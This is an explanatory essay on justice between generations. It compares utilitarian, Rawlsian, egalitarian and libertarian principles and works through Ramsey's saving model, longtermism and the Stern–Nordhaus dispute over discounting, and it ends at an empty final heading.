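# Utilitarian, Rawlsian, egalitarian and libertarian principles for weighing the welfare of present and future generations

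## What makes justice between generations a separate problem

Intergenerational justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy that deals with what people living at one time owe to people living at another. Public debt, pensions, climate change and the depletion of natural resources all raise the question. So does every decision about how much to invest, since the next generation will not inherit the wealth that this one consumes. Welfare economists, who rank economic outcomes by how well people fare in them, also study the subject.

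The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* traces discussion of posterity back to antiquity, but the systematic theories are recent. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey modelled how much a nation should save to maximize welfare over time. In 1971 the American political philosopher John Rawls gave the first systematic account of obligations to future people within a theory of justice. Since the 1980s much of the debate has concerned Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which is that a choice that also determines who will exist seems to make no one worse off.

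### Generations, welfare and saving

*Justice Between Generations* (Meijers 2018) begins by distinguishing two common meanings of "generation": an age group and a birth cohort. Everyone who lives long enough passes through an age group such as people aged 20 to 30, but people belong to a birth cohort, such as those born between 1945 and 1955, for life. Justice over the long run concerns cohorts, so "generation" means a birth cohort from here on.

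The distinction matters because the old often own more than the young. If today's young will own just as much at the same age, the two cohorts are equal over their whole lives. Rawls and Thomas Nagel therefore proposed comparing whole lives. Some philosophers object that a wide gap between old and young at a given moment can be unjust even if it evens out later, but that dispute has little effect on questions about saving for posterity.

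Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. A welfare stream lists the lifetime welfare of a typical member of each generation in order of time, so (10, 11, 13) describes three generations, each a little better off than the one before. Using a single number for each generation hides the gap between its rich and its poor. The list also wrongly suggests that one generation ends before the next begins. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on an academic blog, uses the overlap between generations to criticise the usual picture of the living dividing resources between themselves and the unborn. It argues that a rule giving less weight to later welfare also favours older people over the younger people alive beside them. This is a fair correction for parents and children, but it matters much less for people born three centuries from now, whose lives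 will not overlap with those of anyone now living.

Each generation hands capital to the next. In *Theories of intergenerational justice*, Gosseries (2008) defines this capital broadly, including technology, institutions, culture and the natural environment as well as buildings and machines. Generational saving means handing on more of this capital than one's own generation received, and dissaving means handing on less. A generation whose members all have large bank balances may still be dissaving if it has ruined the soil. The definition covers only the total amount of capital, and whether motorways can make up for lost species is a separate dispute.

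A theory can require, allow or forbid saving, and it can do the same for dissaving. That makes nine combinations, but three are contradictory, because a theory that requires one must forbid the other. Of the remaining six, the one that forbids both looks the strangest. It obliges each generation to hand on exactly what it received. Verdicts can also change with circumstances, so a theory might require a poor society to save but only allow a rich one to do so.

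Saving and dissaving are measured against what a generation inherited, but a theory of justice need not use that baseline. Gosseries illustrates the choice with an unstaffed mountain hut, where a notice might tell hikers to leave the hut clean, as clean as they found it, or as clean as they would have liked to find it. Hikers who arrive at a filthy hut must clean it under the first notice but may leave it filthy under the second. *What is Intergenerational Justice?* (Gosseries 2024) draws the same contrast with numbers. Suppose people inherited ten units of something per head and need five for a decent life. They owe the next generation ten units per head if the standard is what they inherited, and five if it is what people need.

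### How later generations differ from contemporaries

People whose lives never overlap cannot trade, cooperate or return favours as contemporaries can. Someone alive today can plant a forest for the people of 2200, who can give nothing back. This is a severe problem for theories that hold that rules are just because self-interested people would each gain by accepting them. As Gosseries sets out, a defender of such a theory has to show that every generation gains under the rule and will actually keep to it, and both are hard to show when the parties never meet and cannot punish one another.

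One possible solution relies on the overlap between generations. The young and the old exchange benefits, and the young then grow old alongside a new generation, so these links may form a chain that reaches the distant future. But the chain might not protect people far in the future because, as Gosseries points out, it could be rational for each generation to accept a rule under which the stock of resources shrinks a little at every handover.

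Another possible solution is indirect reciprocity, the idea that because we received something from our predecessors, we owe our successors at least as much. This view allows saving and forbids dissaving, and it probably explains why many people feel that squandering an inheritance is a kind of free-riding. But the first generation received nothing, and so would owe nothing. The same problem arises for later generations, since each is the first to hold whatever it invents. Gosseries has a more damaging objection. A person born with several severe disabilities may never return as much as others give her, and few people think that this settles what others owe her. If reciprocity does not determine what contemporaries owe each other, it is odd to base all obligations between generations on it.

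Future generations do benefit the present one to some extent. A company that spends money on research counts on unborn customers, and a state that issues long-dated debt counts on unborn taxpayers. Much present investment would be pointless if no successors were expected. But the benefit comes from the expectation itself, which the unborn cannot withdraw to protest how they are treated.

The second difference is power. Among contemporaries, power shifts, and the weak may one day be strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the imbalance between people now alive and people in the far future is permanent. The living can exhaust a resource, leave poisons behind, and influence what later people will want. Later people cannot vote on any of this or retaliate. The most they can do to us, if the dead have interests at all, is wreck our projects after we die. The philosopher Stephen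 Gardiner calls the danger "the tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation takes a modest benefit for itself and passes on burdens that accumulate for everyone who follows, even if no one intends harm.

Some philosophers conclude that justice does not apply to distant generations. On one view, people owe each other justice because they impose common laws on each other, but the living can impose laws on their descendants, who cannot impose laws on them. Meijers explains that other views base justice on characteristics that people have, such as the capacity to feel for utilitarians and self-ownership for libertarians. The people of 2200 will have feelings and bodies of their own, so on these views a lack of exchange and of equal power is no reason to exclude them.

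The third difference instead favours whoever comes later. Gosseries uses the example of a bag of seeds, which its owners can either eat or sow. Suppose that each seed sown yields three. If the first generation sows ten seeds instead of eating them, the second has thirty more, and if the second sows all thirty, the third has ninety more. The third generation receives this advantage because it comes third, even if it is no larger or more deserving than the others. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant called it strange that earlier generations seem to labour only for the sake of later ones.

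Later generations are the most exposed to their predecessors' carelessness, and they also stand to gain the most from their predecessors' sacrifices. A theory can therefore err by demanding too little of the living or far too much. Gosseries remarks that activists tend to fear doing too little for the future, while theorists struggle to find a principle that does not require too much sacrifice for it. The theorists' task is harder because the number of people still to come may be enormous.

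Finally, the living know less about their successors than about one another. They cannot identify future individuals, and they usually know only the probabilities of a policy's various results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that some predictions become safer the further ahead they reach, such as the prediction that a given resource will have run out. Uncertainty about whether a benefit will arrive also differs from pure time discounting, which counts welfare for less only because it comes later.

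### Four families of principle

Under utilitarianism in the form of sum-ranking, one stream of welfare across generations is better than another if its total is larger, no matter which generation enjoys the welfare.

Rawlsian principles start from maximin, which ranks streams of welfare across generations by how well off the worst-off generation is. Rawls himself instead applied the just savings principle between generations, under which each generation owes the next what it needs to establish or maintain just institutions.

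Strict egalitarians hold that inequality between people is bad in itself, whichever generation they belong to. Two related views drop that claim. On the priority view, a benefit counts for more the worse off the recipient is, and on the sufficiency view, justice requires first of all that everyone has enough.

Libertarians begin with rights as side-constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person even if the results would be better. Many add a Lockean proviso, named after John Locke, which requires anyone who uses or appropriates natural resources to leave enough and as good for others.

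These principles concern how much each generation should have, but they leave open what should be measured, which philosophers call the currency of justice. Welfare is one candidate, and Meijers tests it with a case called Cheap Justice. One generation lives lavishly and leaves behind a damaged planet, but brings up its children to enjoy simple things that use few resources. The children have far less but are just as happy as their parents. Someone who cares only about equal welfare seems unable to call this unjust. Some welfare egalitarians accept the result, while others take it as a reason to measure something else.

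The alternatives also have problems. Resources such as income and wealth are easier to count, but the same income can support a good life in one setting and a miserable one in another. Opportunities, or capabilities (what a person is really able to do and be), lie somewhere between resources and welfare. Basic needs are particularly useful over long periods, because we can't ask the people of 2200 what they will prefer, but we can safely assume that they will need food. However, a list of basic needs covers little of what makes a life go well, and knowing that everyone's needs are met does not help in choosing between a comfortable future and a splendid one.

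Welfare remains the most convenient currency for comparing principles because sums, minimums and gaps in welfare all make sense, provided that different people's welfare can be placed on one scale. That is a strong assumption, and sum-ranking relies on it more heavily than maximin does. Sum-ranking depends on how much one person gains and another loses, while maximin depends only on who is worst off and how low their welfare is. From here on, "better off" and "worse off" mean higher and lower in welfare unless another currency is named.

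### Four policies for three generations

This example has only three generations, all the same size. Everyone within a generation has the same welfare, the outcomes are certain, and the choice of policy does not affect who is born. The first generation chooses among four policies, and the numbers are the lifetime welfare of each person in a generation.

| Policy | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
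|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gain | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Save | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| Spend | 14 | 8 | 4 |

The bag of seeds can illustrate each row. Under Hold, every generation eats and sows so as to pass on the stock it received. Under Gain, the first generation eats just as well but finds a better strain of seed, which it can pass on without giving anything up. Under Save, the first generation eats less and sows more, so its members live at 7 when they could have lived at 10. Under Spend, the first generation eats into the stock, and each later generation starts out poorer.

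Sum-ranking, maximin and strict egalitarianism need nothing beyond the numbers. A utilitarian adds up each row, a follower of maximin looks for the lowest entry in it, and a strict egalitarian measures how far apart the entries lie. The stories about seeds could be false and all three would rank the rows exactly as before. (Rawls's own savings principle needs one more fact, namely whether just institutions are already in place.)

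A libertarian cannot judge Spend or Save without knowing how the welfare levels came about. Different histories could produce the stream (14, 8, 4) in Spend. The first generation may have cut down a forest that nobody had planted and left bare ground. It may have left the forest as it was and consumed only wealth that its own members had produced. Or it may have done nothing unusual, and a colder climate ruined the harvests of the next two generations. For a defender of the Lockean proviso, Gosseries explains, what matters is whether one person's existence deprives another of something he could otherwise have had. The felled forest and the cold climate are very different cases by that test. In Save, the first generation may have given up its 3 units of welfare freely, as parents often do for their children, or a government may have taken them by force.

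## Utilitarianism: adding up welfare and how much saving it demands

A utilitarian can judge Spend without knowing what happened to the forest, because a unit of welfare counts the same whoever enjoys it and whenever they live. Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of this impartiality in *The Methods of Ethics*, which the economist Partha Dasgupta quotes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019). Sidgwick thought it clear that, from a universal point of view, the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. The one exception he made was for uncertainty about how our actions will affect posterity and whether posterity will exist. This uncertainty justifies multiplying a future benefit by its probability, but not caring less about a future benefit that is certain.

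On its own the claim sounds harmless. It becomes demanding once capital can grow, as the bag of seeds did.

### Ramsey's model

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined a community that lasts for ever and whose numbers never change. It owns a stock of capital, K, which yields an output of F(K) a year. People consume an amount C and save the rest, so capital grows by F(K) − C a year. Their welfare, U(C), rises with consumption, but each extra unit of consumption adds less than the one before. Economists call this diminishing marginal welfare, and U′(C) stands for the welfare that one more unit would add at consumption C. (Ramsey also subtracted the burden of work, which makes no difference to what follows.)

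A utilitarian chooses consumption at every date to maximize the sum of welfare over all time. Ramsey refused to discount later welfare in this sum and called discounting "ethically indefensible". He also assumed that no war or earthquake would destroy the savings, that no later generation would selfishly consume them, and that growing wealth would be the only source of inventions.

A sum of welfare over endless time may not exist. Dasgupta shows this with an example that he attributes to David Gale, in which a society lives off a cake that never spoils and never grows, so F(K) is zero. Suppose the cake has 100 units and each person's welfare is the square root of their consumption. If the first 10 people share it equally, total welfare is about 32. If the first 100 people share it, the total is 100, and if the first 10,000 share it, the total is 1,000. Spreading the cake more thinly always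 helps, because a hungry person gains more from a slice than a full person loses by giving it up. But dividing it equally among the infinitely many people who will ever live gives each of them nothing, which is the worst division. Every division has a better one, so none is best. If a person with no cake has negative welfare, the total is minus infinity however the cake is divided, because infinitely many people get almost none.

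In Ramsey's own economy, by contrast, capital grows. He assumed that welfare has an upper limit, either because more capital eventually stops yielding more income or because people eventually have no use for more. He called the highest level the economy can reach or approach Bliss, written B. He then added up the amount by which welfare falls short of Bliss at each date, rather than welfare itself, and looked for the policy that makes this total smallest. If the community saves enough to approach Bliss quickly, the shortfalls shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A policy that leaves people a fixed distance below Bliss for ever has an infinite total shortfall, so it is worse than any policy whose total is finite.

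This repair does not work for the cake-eaters, who never get near Bliss. As Dasgupta recounts, Sukhamoy Chakravarty pointed out in 1962 that the sum of shortfalls can also be infinite. Later economists therefore often ask only whether one policy's running total of welfare eventually stays ahead of another's, a test known as the overtaking criterion.

### The saving rule

Saving more brings Bliss closer but leaves people with less now. Ramsey proved that the best balance obeys one equation at every date:

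(F(K) − C) × U′(C) = B − U(C)

In words, saving times marginal welfare equals the shortfall from Bliss.

His proof adds up the shortfalls over units of capital instead of years. Adding one unit of capital takes 1/(F(K) − C) years, and in each of those years people fall short of Bliss by B − U(C). The total shortfall while adding that unit is therefore (B − U(C)) / (F(K) − C), and the community can choose C separately at each level of capital to make this ratio as small as possible. A small increase in consumption reduces the numerator by U′(C) and the denominator by 1 for each unit of extra consumption. The ratio is smallest when both shrink in the same proportion, which is the saving rule.

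John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a shorter way to reach the result, which can be followed using the figures from Ramsey's own illustration. A family has £500 a year. Its welfare is 3 if it consumes £200 and would be 8 at Bliss. At £200, one more pound adds about 1/60 of a unit of welfare. Suppose the family saves £300 a year and considers spending one extra pound. It would then reach every later stage of its progress 1/300 of a year late. During that delay its welfare is 5 units below Bliss, so it loses 5/300, or 1/60, of a unit, which matches what the extra pound would add. The family should therefore save £300 of its £500. Ramsey admitted that this was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest".

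The rate of interest does not affect the answer unless it is zero. In Keynes's argument, saving a pound less sets the family back by 1/300 of a year whether that pound would have earned 2% or 10%. Ramsey also considered what his assumptions left out. A growing population is a reason to save more. Inventions give reasons both to save more and to save less, because they create new needs but also make income easier to earn. He thought the most serious omission was the possibility of wars and earthquakes, which destroy savings as well as the return on them.

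To get a figure for a whole economy, we need a formula relating welfare, U, to consumption, C. A common choice is U = −C^−(η−1), where η (eta) is greater than 1 and measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person grows richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls to a quarter if η is 2 and to an eighth if η is 3. Welfare is always negative in this formula, but it rises towards zero as consumption grows, so Bliss is zero. If η is 2, for example, welfare is −1/C.

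With η at 2, marginal welfare is 1/C² and the shortfall from Bliss is 1/C. The saving rule requires saving times 1/C² to equal 1/C, so saving equals consumption, or 50% of income. With η at 3, marginal welfare is 2/C³ and the shortfall is 1/C², so saving is half of consumption, or 33% of income. In general, saving is C/(η − 1), which is 1/η of income.

Empirical estimates of η raise the required saving further. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, cites estimates of 1.5 or less, which imply saving at least two-thirds of income. Dasgupta observes that no country saves that much, although China and some others have reached 40–45%. The comparison is rough because capital in this model includes health, knowledge and ecosystems, which national accounts mostly leave out, so some spending on schools would count as saving. Even so, this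 broader definition seems unlikely to close the whole gap.

### Two generations, then a thousand

Much of this demand for saving arises because the future is endless. Suppose instead that there are only two generations. The first has 10 units to consume or save, the second will have 10 even if the first saves nothing, and each unit saved yields 1.5 units for the second. If the first saves s, it consumes 10 − s and the second consumes 10 + 1.5s.

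If welfare is the logarithm of consumption (η = 1), an extra unit is worth 1/C to someone who consumes C. Saving one more unit then lowers the first generation's welfare by 1/(10 − s) and raises the second's by 1.5/(10 + 1.5s). These are equal when s is 5/3, which leaves the first generation with 8.33 and the second with 12.5. The second generation is then 1.5 times as rich as the first, so an extra unit is worth less to it by just enough to cancel the return on investment.

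If welfare is proportional to consumption (η = 0), every unit saved for later generations adds half a unit to total welfare, so the first generation should save everything and starve. With higher values of η, it should save less.

| η | First generation saves | First generation consumes | Second generation consumes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 25.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 12.50 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 9.18 | 11.24 |
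| 3 | 0.55 | 9.45 | 10.82 |

With logarithmic welfare (η = 1), the first of two generations saves only a sixth of what it has. In Ramsey's endless economy, the best saving share rises towards 100% as η falls towards 1. The shares differ because saving benefits one later generation in the first case and endlessly many in the second.

Arrow isolates this effect with an investment that only the first generation can make and that yields a small return to each of infinitely many later generations. Each unit the first generation gives up lowers its own welfare by a finite amount and benefits all the later ones, however slightly. Giving up more would therefore always be better, until it had nothing left to give up.

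The effect can also arise when the future is finite. Suppose that every generation has 10 units, that welfare is logarithmic, and that each unit the first generation gives up brings every later generation 0.05 units. With 20 later generations, the first should give up nothing, because each unit it gave up would bring them only one unit in total. With 100 later generations it should give up 7.9 of its 10 units, and with 1,000 it should give up 9.8.

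### The sacrifice of early generations

Sum-ranking ranks the four policies Save (39), Gain (34), Hold (30) and Spend (26). Few people will object to the bottom of that list, but placing Save above Gain is troubling. Compared with Gain, Save leaves the first generation 3 units worse off, the second 1 unit better off and the third 7 units better off, even though the second and third are already better off than the first under Gain.

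In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls objected that utilitarianism may require heavy sacrifices from poor generations to make much richer ones richer still. Gosseries traces the problem to the theory's focus on total welfare rather than how much each person gets. He adds that parents' affection for their children may push saving even higher, though parents who enjoy giving sacrifice less by doing so.

Ramsey's model shows how unequal the burden of saving can be. If the return on capital is 5% a year, the figure Dasgupta uses, and η is 2, the community starts by consuming only half its income, and its consumption then grows by 2.5% a year. Consumption takes about 28 years to reach the level the community could have had from the start by saving nothing. After a century, it is six times that level. The sacrifice falls on those alive in the first few decades, who are the poorest of all the generations.

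Gosseries takes the objection further, arguing that if nobody knows how many generations are still to come, every generation must keep saving, and that on one interpretation the result is an everlasting sacrifice that benefits no one. This is true if welfare is proportional to consumption, because each generation would then pass everything on and none would consume anything. It is not true in Ramsey's model with η at 2, where every generation saves half its income forever. Because income grows, half of it is soon more than the whole of the original income, and later generations live very well.

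Utilitarians usually answer the charge of sacrifice by pointing to diminishing marginal welfare, which makes it wasteful to take from the poor and give to the rich. The two-generation table supports this answer, since raising η from 0 to 1 cuts the first generation's saving from 10 units to 1.67. But the size of the reduction depends on the value of η. Ramsey's model needs an η of 5 to bring the saving rate down to 20%, which means that doubling a person's consumption would cut the value of an extra unit to one thirty-second of what it was.

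Diminishing marginal welfare doesn't help with Save and Gain either. The numbers in those streams are levels of welfare, so they already allow for a rich person getting less out of an extra meal. A utilitarian who gives more weight to a unit of welfare when it goes to a worse-off generation has moved to the priority view.

Economists often lower the required saving by discounting later welfare, which Ramsey refused to do. Arrow thought some discount was unavoidable, because he found a saving rate of two-thirds an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the people doing the saving. But he was still drawn to Sidgwick's claim, and he looked for a way to accept both the claim and a discount.

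### A permission to favour oneself

Arrow's solution is that morality may require us to treat everyone else equally without requiring each of us to give up everything for the result. He then found that others had made the same point, above all the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argued that people may give extra weight to their own interests. Applied to generations, this principle allows each one to maximize a weighted sum in which its own welfare counts for more than that of any later generation, and all later generations count equally. Arrow cites a 1994 survey in which people reasoned roughly like this, giving benefits a hundred years away very little more weight than benefits two hundred years away.

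With this change to the theory, Save still has the best outcome, but the first generation no longer has a duty to choose it. In the two-generation case with logarithmic welfare, the first generation is permitted to save nothing if it gives its own welfare at least one and a half times the weight of the second's.

Arrow's lecture does not specify how much weight the permission should give, and the four policies show why the amount matters. A first generation that counts its own welfare slightly more than 2.7 times as heavily as that of each later generation will prefer Gain to Save, as critics of utilitarianism would like. If it counts its own welfare more than three times as heavily, it will rank Spend first. So a permission large enough to excuse people from giving up 3 units is nearly large enough to let them run down their grandchildren's inheritance. A defender can reply that the permission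 covers refusing to give but not taking. That seems right to many people, but it relies on a distinction between harming and not helping that is central to libertarianism and absent from sum-ranking.

Giving the first generation's welfare a fixed extra weight also does little to reduce its sacrifice when the future is very long. With 1,000 later generations and a return of 0.05 units to each, the first generation must give up 9.8 of its 10 units, or 9.6 if it counts its own welfare twice as heavily as that of each later generation. With infinitely many successors, no fixed weight would protect it from such a large sacrifice.

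Arrow's own solution was that each generation decides only how much capital to leave its immediate successor, which then makes its own choice. A generation that expects its successors to favour themselves must therefore estimate how much of its sacrifice they will pass on. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had analysed this as a game in 1968. In the simplest version, generations save roughly as much as they would if everyone discounted later welfare at a constant rate, although none of them does. Arrow took this result as a foundation for discounting, but it is more convincing as an explanation of how generations with mixed motives would behave than as a proof that their behaviour is right.

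People also favour those close to them, and Mogensen argues in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* that this is compatible with believing that everyone matters equally. He cares more about his wife than about strangers, but he does not think that strangers have a lower moral status or that they too ought to care more about her. In the same way, people might give their children more weight than their grandchildren, and their grandchildren more than remote descendants, without thinking that anyone's welfare matters less because of when they live. Parfit had objected that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen disagrees, because most of us think that the reasons against diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one would be much stronger for someone whose own child was the one.

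### Longtermism

The current form of the demand is longtermism, roughly the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The strong version holds that effects on the far future are often the most important feature of what we do now. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) defends the strong version, starting from the enormous number of people who could still live and Sidgwick's premise that the importance of an event does not depend on when it happens.

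The sacrifice is of a different kind, though. Ramsey's community saves to make its successors richer, and each extra unit does them less good as they grow rich. Longtermists are often more concerned to prevent human extinction. What they hope to secure is whole lives, and a life is not worth less because the person living it would be prosperous, so diminishing marginal welfare offers the present generation much less protection. (Whether it is a loss if people never come to exist is a further question, on which total and average versions of utilitarianism differ.)

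Adding up welfare across generations can favour future people by extreme margins. Justice Everywhere's *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* compares what $100 can achieve. Spent on bednets, it saves about 0.025 lives. Longtermists estimate that the same sum would save around 300,000 additional lives if spent on asteroid deflection, and 200 million if spent on pandemic preparedness. Anyone who accepts these figures and simply adds up the lives saved would always choose the longtermist projects over bednets. Repeated often enough, such choices would shift resources away from people in need today, particularly in low-income countries. Rawls's objection about the first generation therefore also applies to the poorest people now alive.

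MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley reply that longtermist efforts require comparatively small personal sacrifices, and they conclude that we are morally required to make them. Their conclusion relies on the principle that people must choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint applies, and their permissions to favour themselves are comparatively minor. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes and defends this principle. It is compatible with Arrow's permission, as long as high enough stakes can outweigh that permission. How demanding the principle is depends on how much there is to do. If a few cheap projects would deal with most of the danger, the requirement is mild, but if there is always another project with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, it may have no natural stopping point.

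In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter of the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley accept that the strong version asks too much of governments. A government that followed it would bear extreme costs for minuscule reductions in risk. It might build self-sustaining underground colonies, whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies with even a slight risk. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks, which voters would not tolerate.

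Their alternative is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and they judge that these would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even with a low official value for saving a life and a high discount rate, that reduction is worth $646 billion to Americans, including about $517 billion to those already alive. On these figures, the present generation should pay for the measures out of self-interest. The 0.1-point estimate is a judgement that nobody can check against past cases, but the measures would still be worth their cost to people already alive if the true reduction were a fifth smaller.

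Shulman and Thornley also argue that this policy would reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by almost as much as the strong longtermist one. If so, most of the conflict between generations disappears in practice. Some conflict remains over spending that does little for the living, such as building refuges from which survivors could rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would have governments spend only what present citizens are willing to pay for such measures. That is a reasonable rule for a democracy, but citizens who refuse to pay may still be acting wrongly, and a strict utilitarian would say that many of them are.

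Other recent work reduces the demand in principle. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they leave open whether a more expansive one is true. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, questions the assumption of equality. He argues that people who will live in two thousand years already have rights against us, as "expected persons" who will probably exist, but that these rights are weaker than those of people alive now. These weaker rights would still forbid us to ruin the climate for trivial benefits. On his account, strong longtermism is false, though the far future can remain one key priority among others.

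A follower of Sidgwick could answer that helping future people already has a lower expected value because they might never exist. Reducing that value again because they do not exist yet seems to penalize them twice. Floris relies on rights rather than expected totals, so this answer will not persuade him, but it shows how much of Sidgwick's view he has to give up.

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson proves a series of impossibility results about rejecting longtermism on purely moral grounds. They show that anyone who would reject it even if we had promising ways of helping vast numbers of future people must accept severe theoretical drawbacks. He thinks sceptics would do better to dispute the facts, for instance by arguing that we have no promising way to help people that far in the future.

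## Whether later welfare should count for less

Sidgwick's premise that welfare counts the same no matter when people live supports both Ramsey's high saving rate and longtermism. Many economists who find those demands excessive reject the premise and discount later welfare. But "discounting" has two meanings, and much of the argument over it comes from confusing them.

Discounting consumption means giving less weight to money or goods because someone will have them later. Utilitarians can accept this if future people will be richer than we are, because richer people gain less from an extra pound. Pure time discounting means giving less weight to welfare itself because it comes later. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, uses the example of curing a headache. Even if the sufferer's psychology, her circumstances and what she deserves stay the same, pure time discounting makes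 the cure worth less if the headache comes in a later year. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) point out in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* that, at a rate of 2% a year, a life that begins 35 years from now counts for half as much as an otherwise identical life that begins today.

### The Ramsey equation

Suppose a society gives up one unit of consumption this year and gets back 1 + r units next year. We want the value of r that leaves total welfare unchanged.

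Giving up the unit costs U′(C) in welfare, where C is this year's consumption per person. If consumption grows at a yearly rate g, people next year consume C(1 + g), so each unit that comes back adds U′(C(1 + g)). In the welfare formula used above for Ramsey's model, marginal welfare is proportional to C^−η, which means that a year's growth divides the value of a unit by (1 + g)^η. If we also count next year's welfare for less, at the pure rate δ, we divide by 1 + δ as well. The loss and the gain balance when

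1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η

For small rates this is very nearly

r = δ + ηg

Economists call this the Ramsey equation, and r is the consumption discount rate. A small project raises total welfare if its return is higher than r. If δ is zero, η is 2 and g is 2%, the exact formula gives an r of 4.04% and the short one gives 4%.

The term ηg reflects the assumption that later people will be richer. If they will be poorer, it becomes negative. With δ at 0.1%, η at 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, r is −1.9%, and a loss of 1,000,000 a century from now counts as a loss of about 6.8 million today. Chichilnisky and her co-authors therefore think it is a serious misunderstanding to speak of "the" discount rate. The right rate depends on how well off people turn out to be, and so partly on the policies we choose.

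### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, whose own model favoured a slower start, objected to the review's discount rate. Greaves attributes their disagreement about how much to cut almost entirely to this rate. This table gives the values that Greaves lists in *Discounting for climate change* for Stern, Nordhaus and a third economist, Martin Weitzman. The last column applies each rate to a loss of 1,000,000 a hundred years from now.

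| | δ | η | g | r | Value of the loss today |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 249,000 |
| Nordhaus (2008) | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 7,600 |
| Weitzman (2007) | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 2,900 |

Other accounts of the dispute put Nordhaus's δ at 1.5% and his r at 5.5%, which would reduce the loss to about 4,700. With either set of figures, Stern would have spent more than thirty times as much as Nordhaus to prevent it.

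δ accounts for only a quarter of the gap between 1.4% and 5%, or a third if Nordhaus's δ was 1.5%, though people often remember the dispute as being about whether future people matter less. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and changed nothing else, his rate would have been 4.1% and the loss would have been 18,000. A 2005 French government report set δ at zero and still reached a rate of 4%, because it used a growth forecast of 2% and an η of 2. So someone can count every generation's welfare equally and still discount consumption steeply.

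Much therefore depends on η. The economist Arthur Okun's "leaky bucket" is one way to find out what value a person accepts. We might take £40,000 from someone who has £100,000 and lose all but £10,000 of it before it reaches someone who has £20,000. Anyone who thinks this leaves things neither better nor worse overall is committed to an η of about 1.2. Other methods give different values. Greaves cites a range of 2 to 4 inferred from the insurance people buy, and values inferred from British income tax that fell from 1.97 in the 1970s to 1.3 or 1.4 in the late 1990s.

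These methods may measure different things. In the standard model, the same η represents attitudes to risk, to inequality between contemporaries and to inequality between generations. But someone might care a great deal about poverty alongside wealth, because it brings humiliation and exclusion, and care much less that the Victorians were poorer than we are. The effect of a higher η is also less clear than the equation suggests. It makes helping descendants who will be richer than we are less worthwhile, but it makes helping poor descendants more worthwhile, and some may well be poor even if the average person is rich.

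Some economists would avoid these judgements by taking r from the market. One argument is that interest rates show how people actually trade present consumption for future consumption, and a democratic government should respect that. Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that interest rates are facts about what many individuals chose in very imperfect capital markets, and that such facts rarely settle an ethical question. Another argument is that a government should not accept a return of 3% from a project if it could earn 5% elsewhere. That is true, but it doesn't determine r. If r is 1.4%, the project with a 3% return is better than consuming the money now and worse than investing it at 5%. The better investment is therefore a good reason to reject the project only if the government would actually invest the money there instead of consuming it.

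### Arguments against pure time discounting

Ramsey's view that pure time discounting is indefensible had a long line of English supporters. The economist Roy Harrod called such discounting a "polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". His strong language is not an argument, and anyone who does not share the intuition needs other reasons to reject it.

Tyler Cowen used the Pareto principle to argue against discounting later welfare. The principle ranks a state of affairs as better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Greaves explains the argument with the case of Sarah, whose lifetime welfare would be 50 if she lived now and 55 if she lived a hundred years later, with nobody else affected. The Pareto principle therefore ranks the later life as better. At a discount rate (δ) of 1% a year, however, her 55 units count as about 20, so the discounted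 total is lower if she lives later. The case is hypothetical, but it shows that a discounted total can fall when the only change is that one person lives later and has a better life.

If δ is 1% a year and applies to the past as well as the future, a death 500 years ago was about 145 times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. Discounting only what lies in the future of whoever is judging avoids this, but then people's judgements change as time passes, even though they learn nothing new. Greaves's example is Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but discounts his future enjoyment by 60% a day. On Monday he can choose one doughnut for Tuesday or two for Wednesday. He values the one at 0.4 and the two at 0.32, so he chooses the one. On Wednesday, when neither day is in the future, he thinks two would have been better, as he could have predicted on Monday.

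This fault is milder than it may look, because Ben regrets his choice but never tries to reverse it while he still can. In the case of generations, our successors will judge our choices by a standard under which we chose wrongly, and we know this in advance. A defender of discounting can accept that, though less easily if the defence was that discounting is simply the correct view of what welfare is worth.

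### Arguments for it

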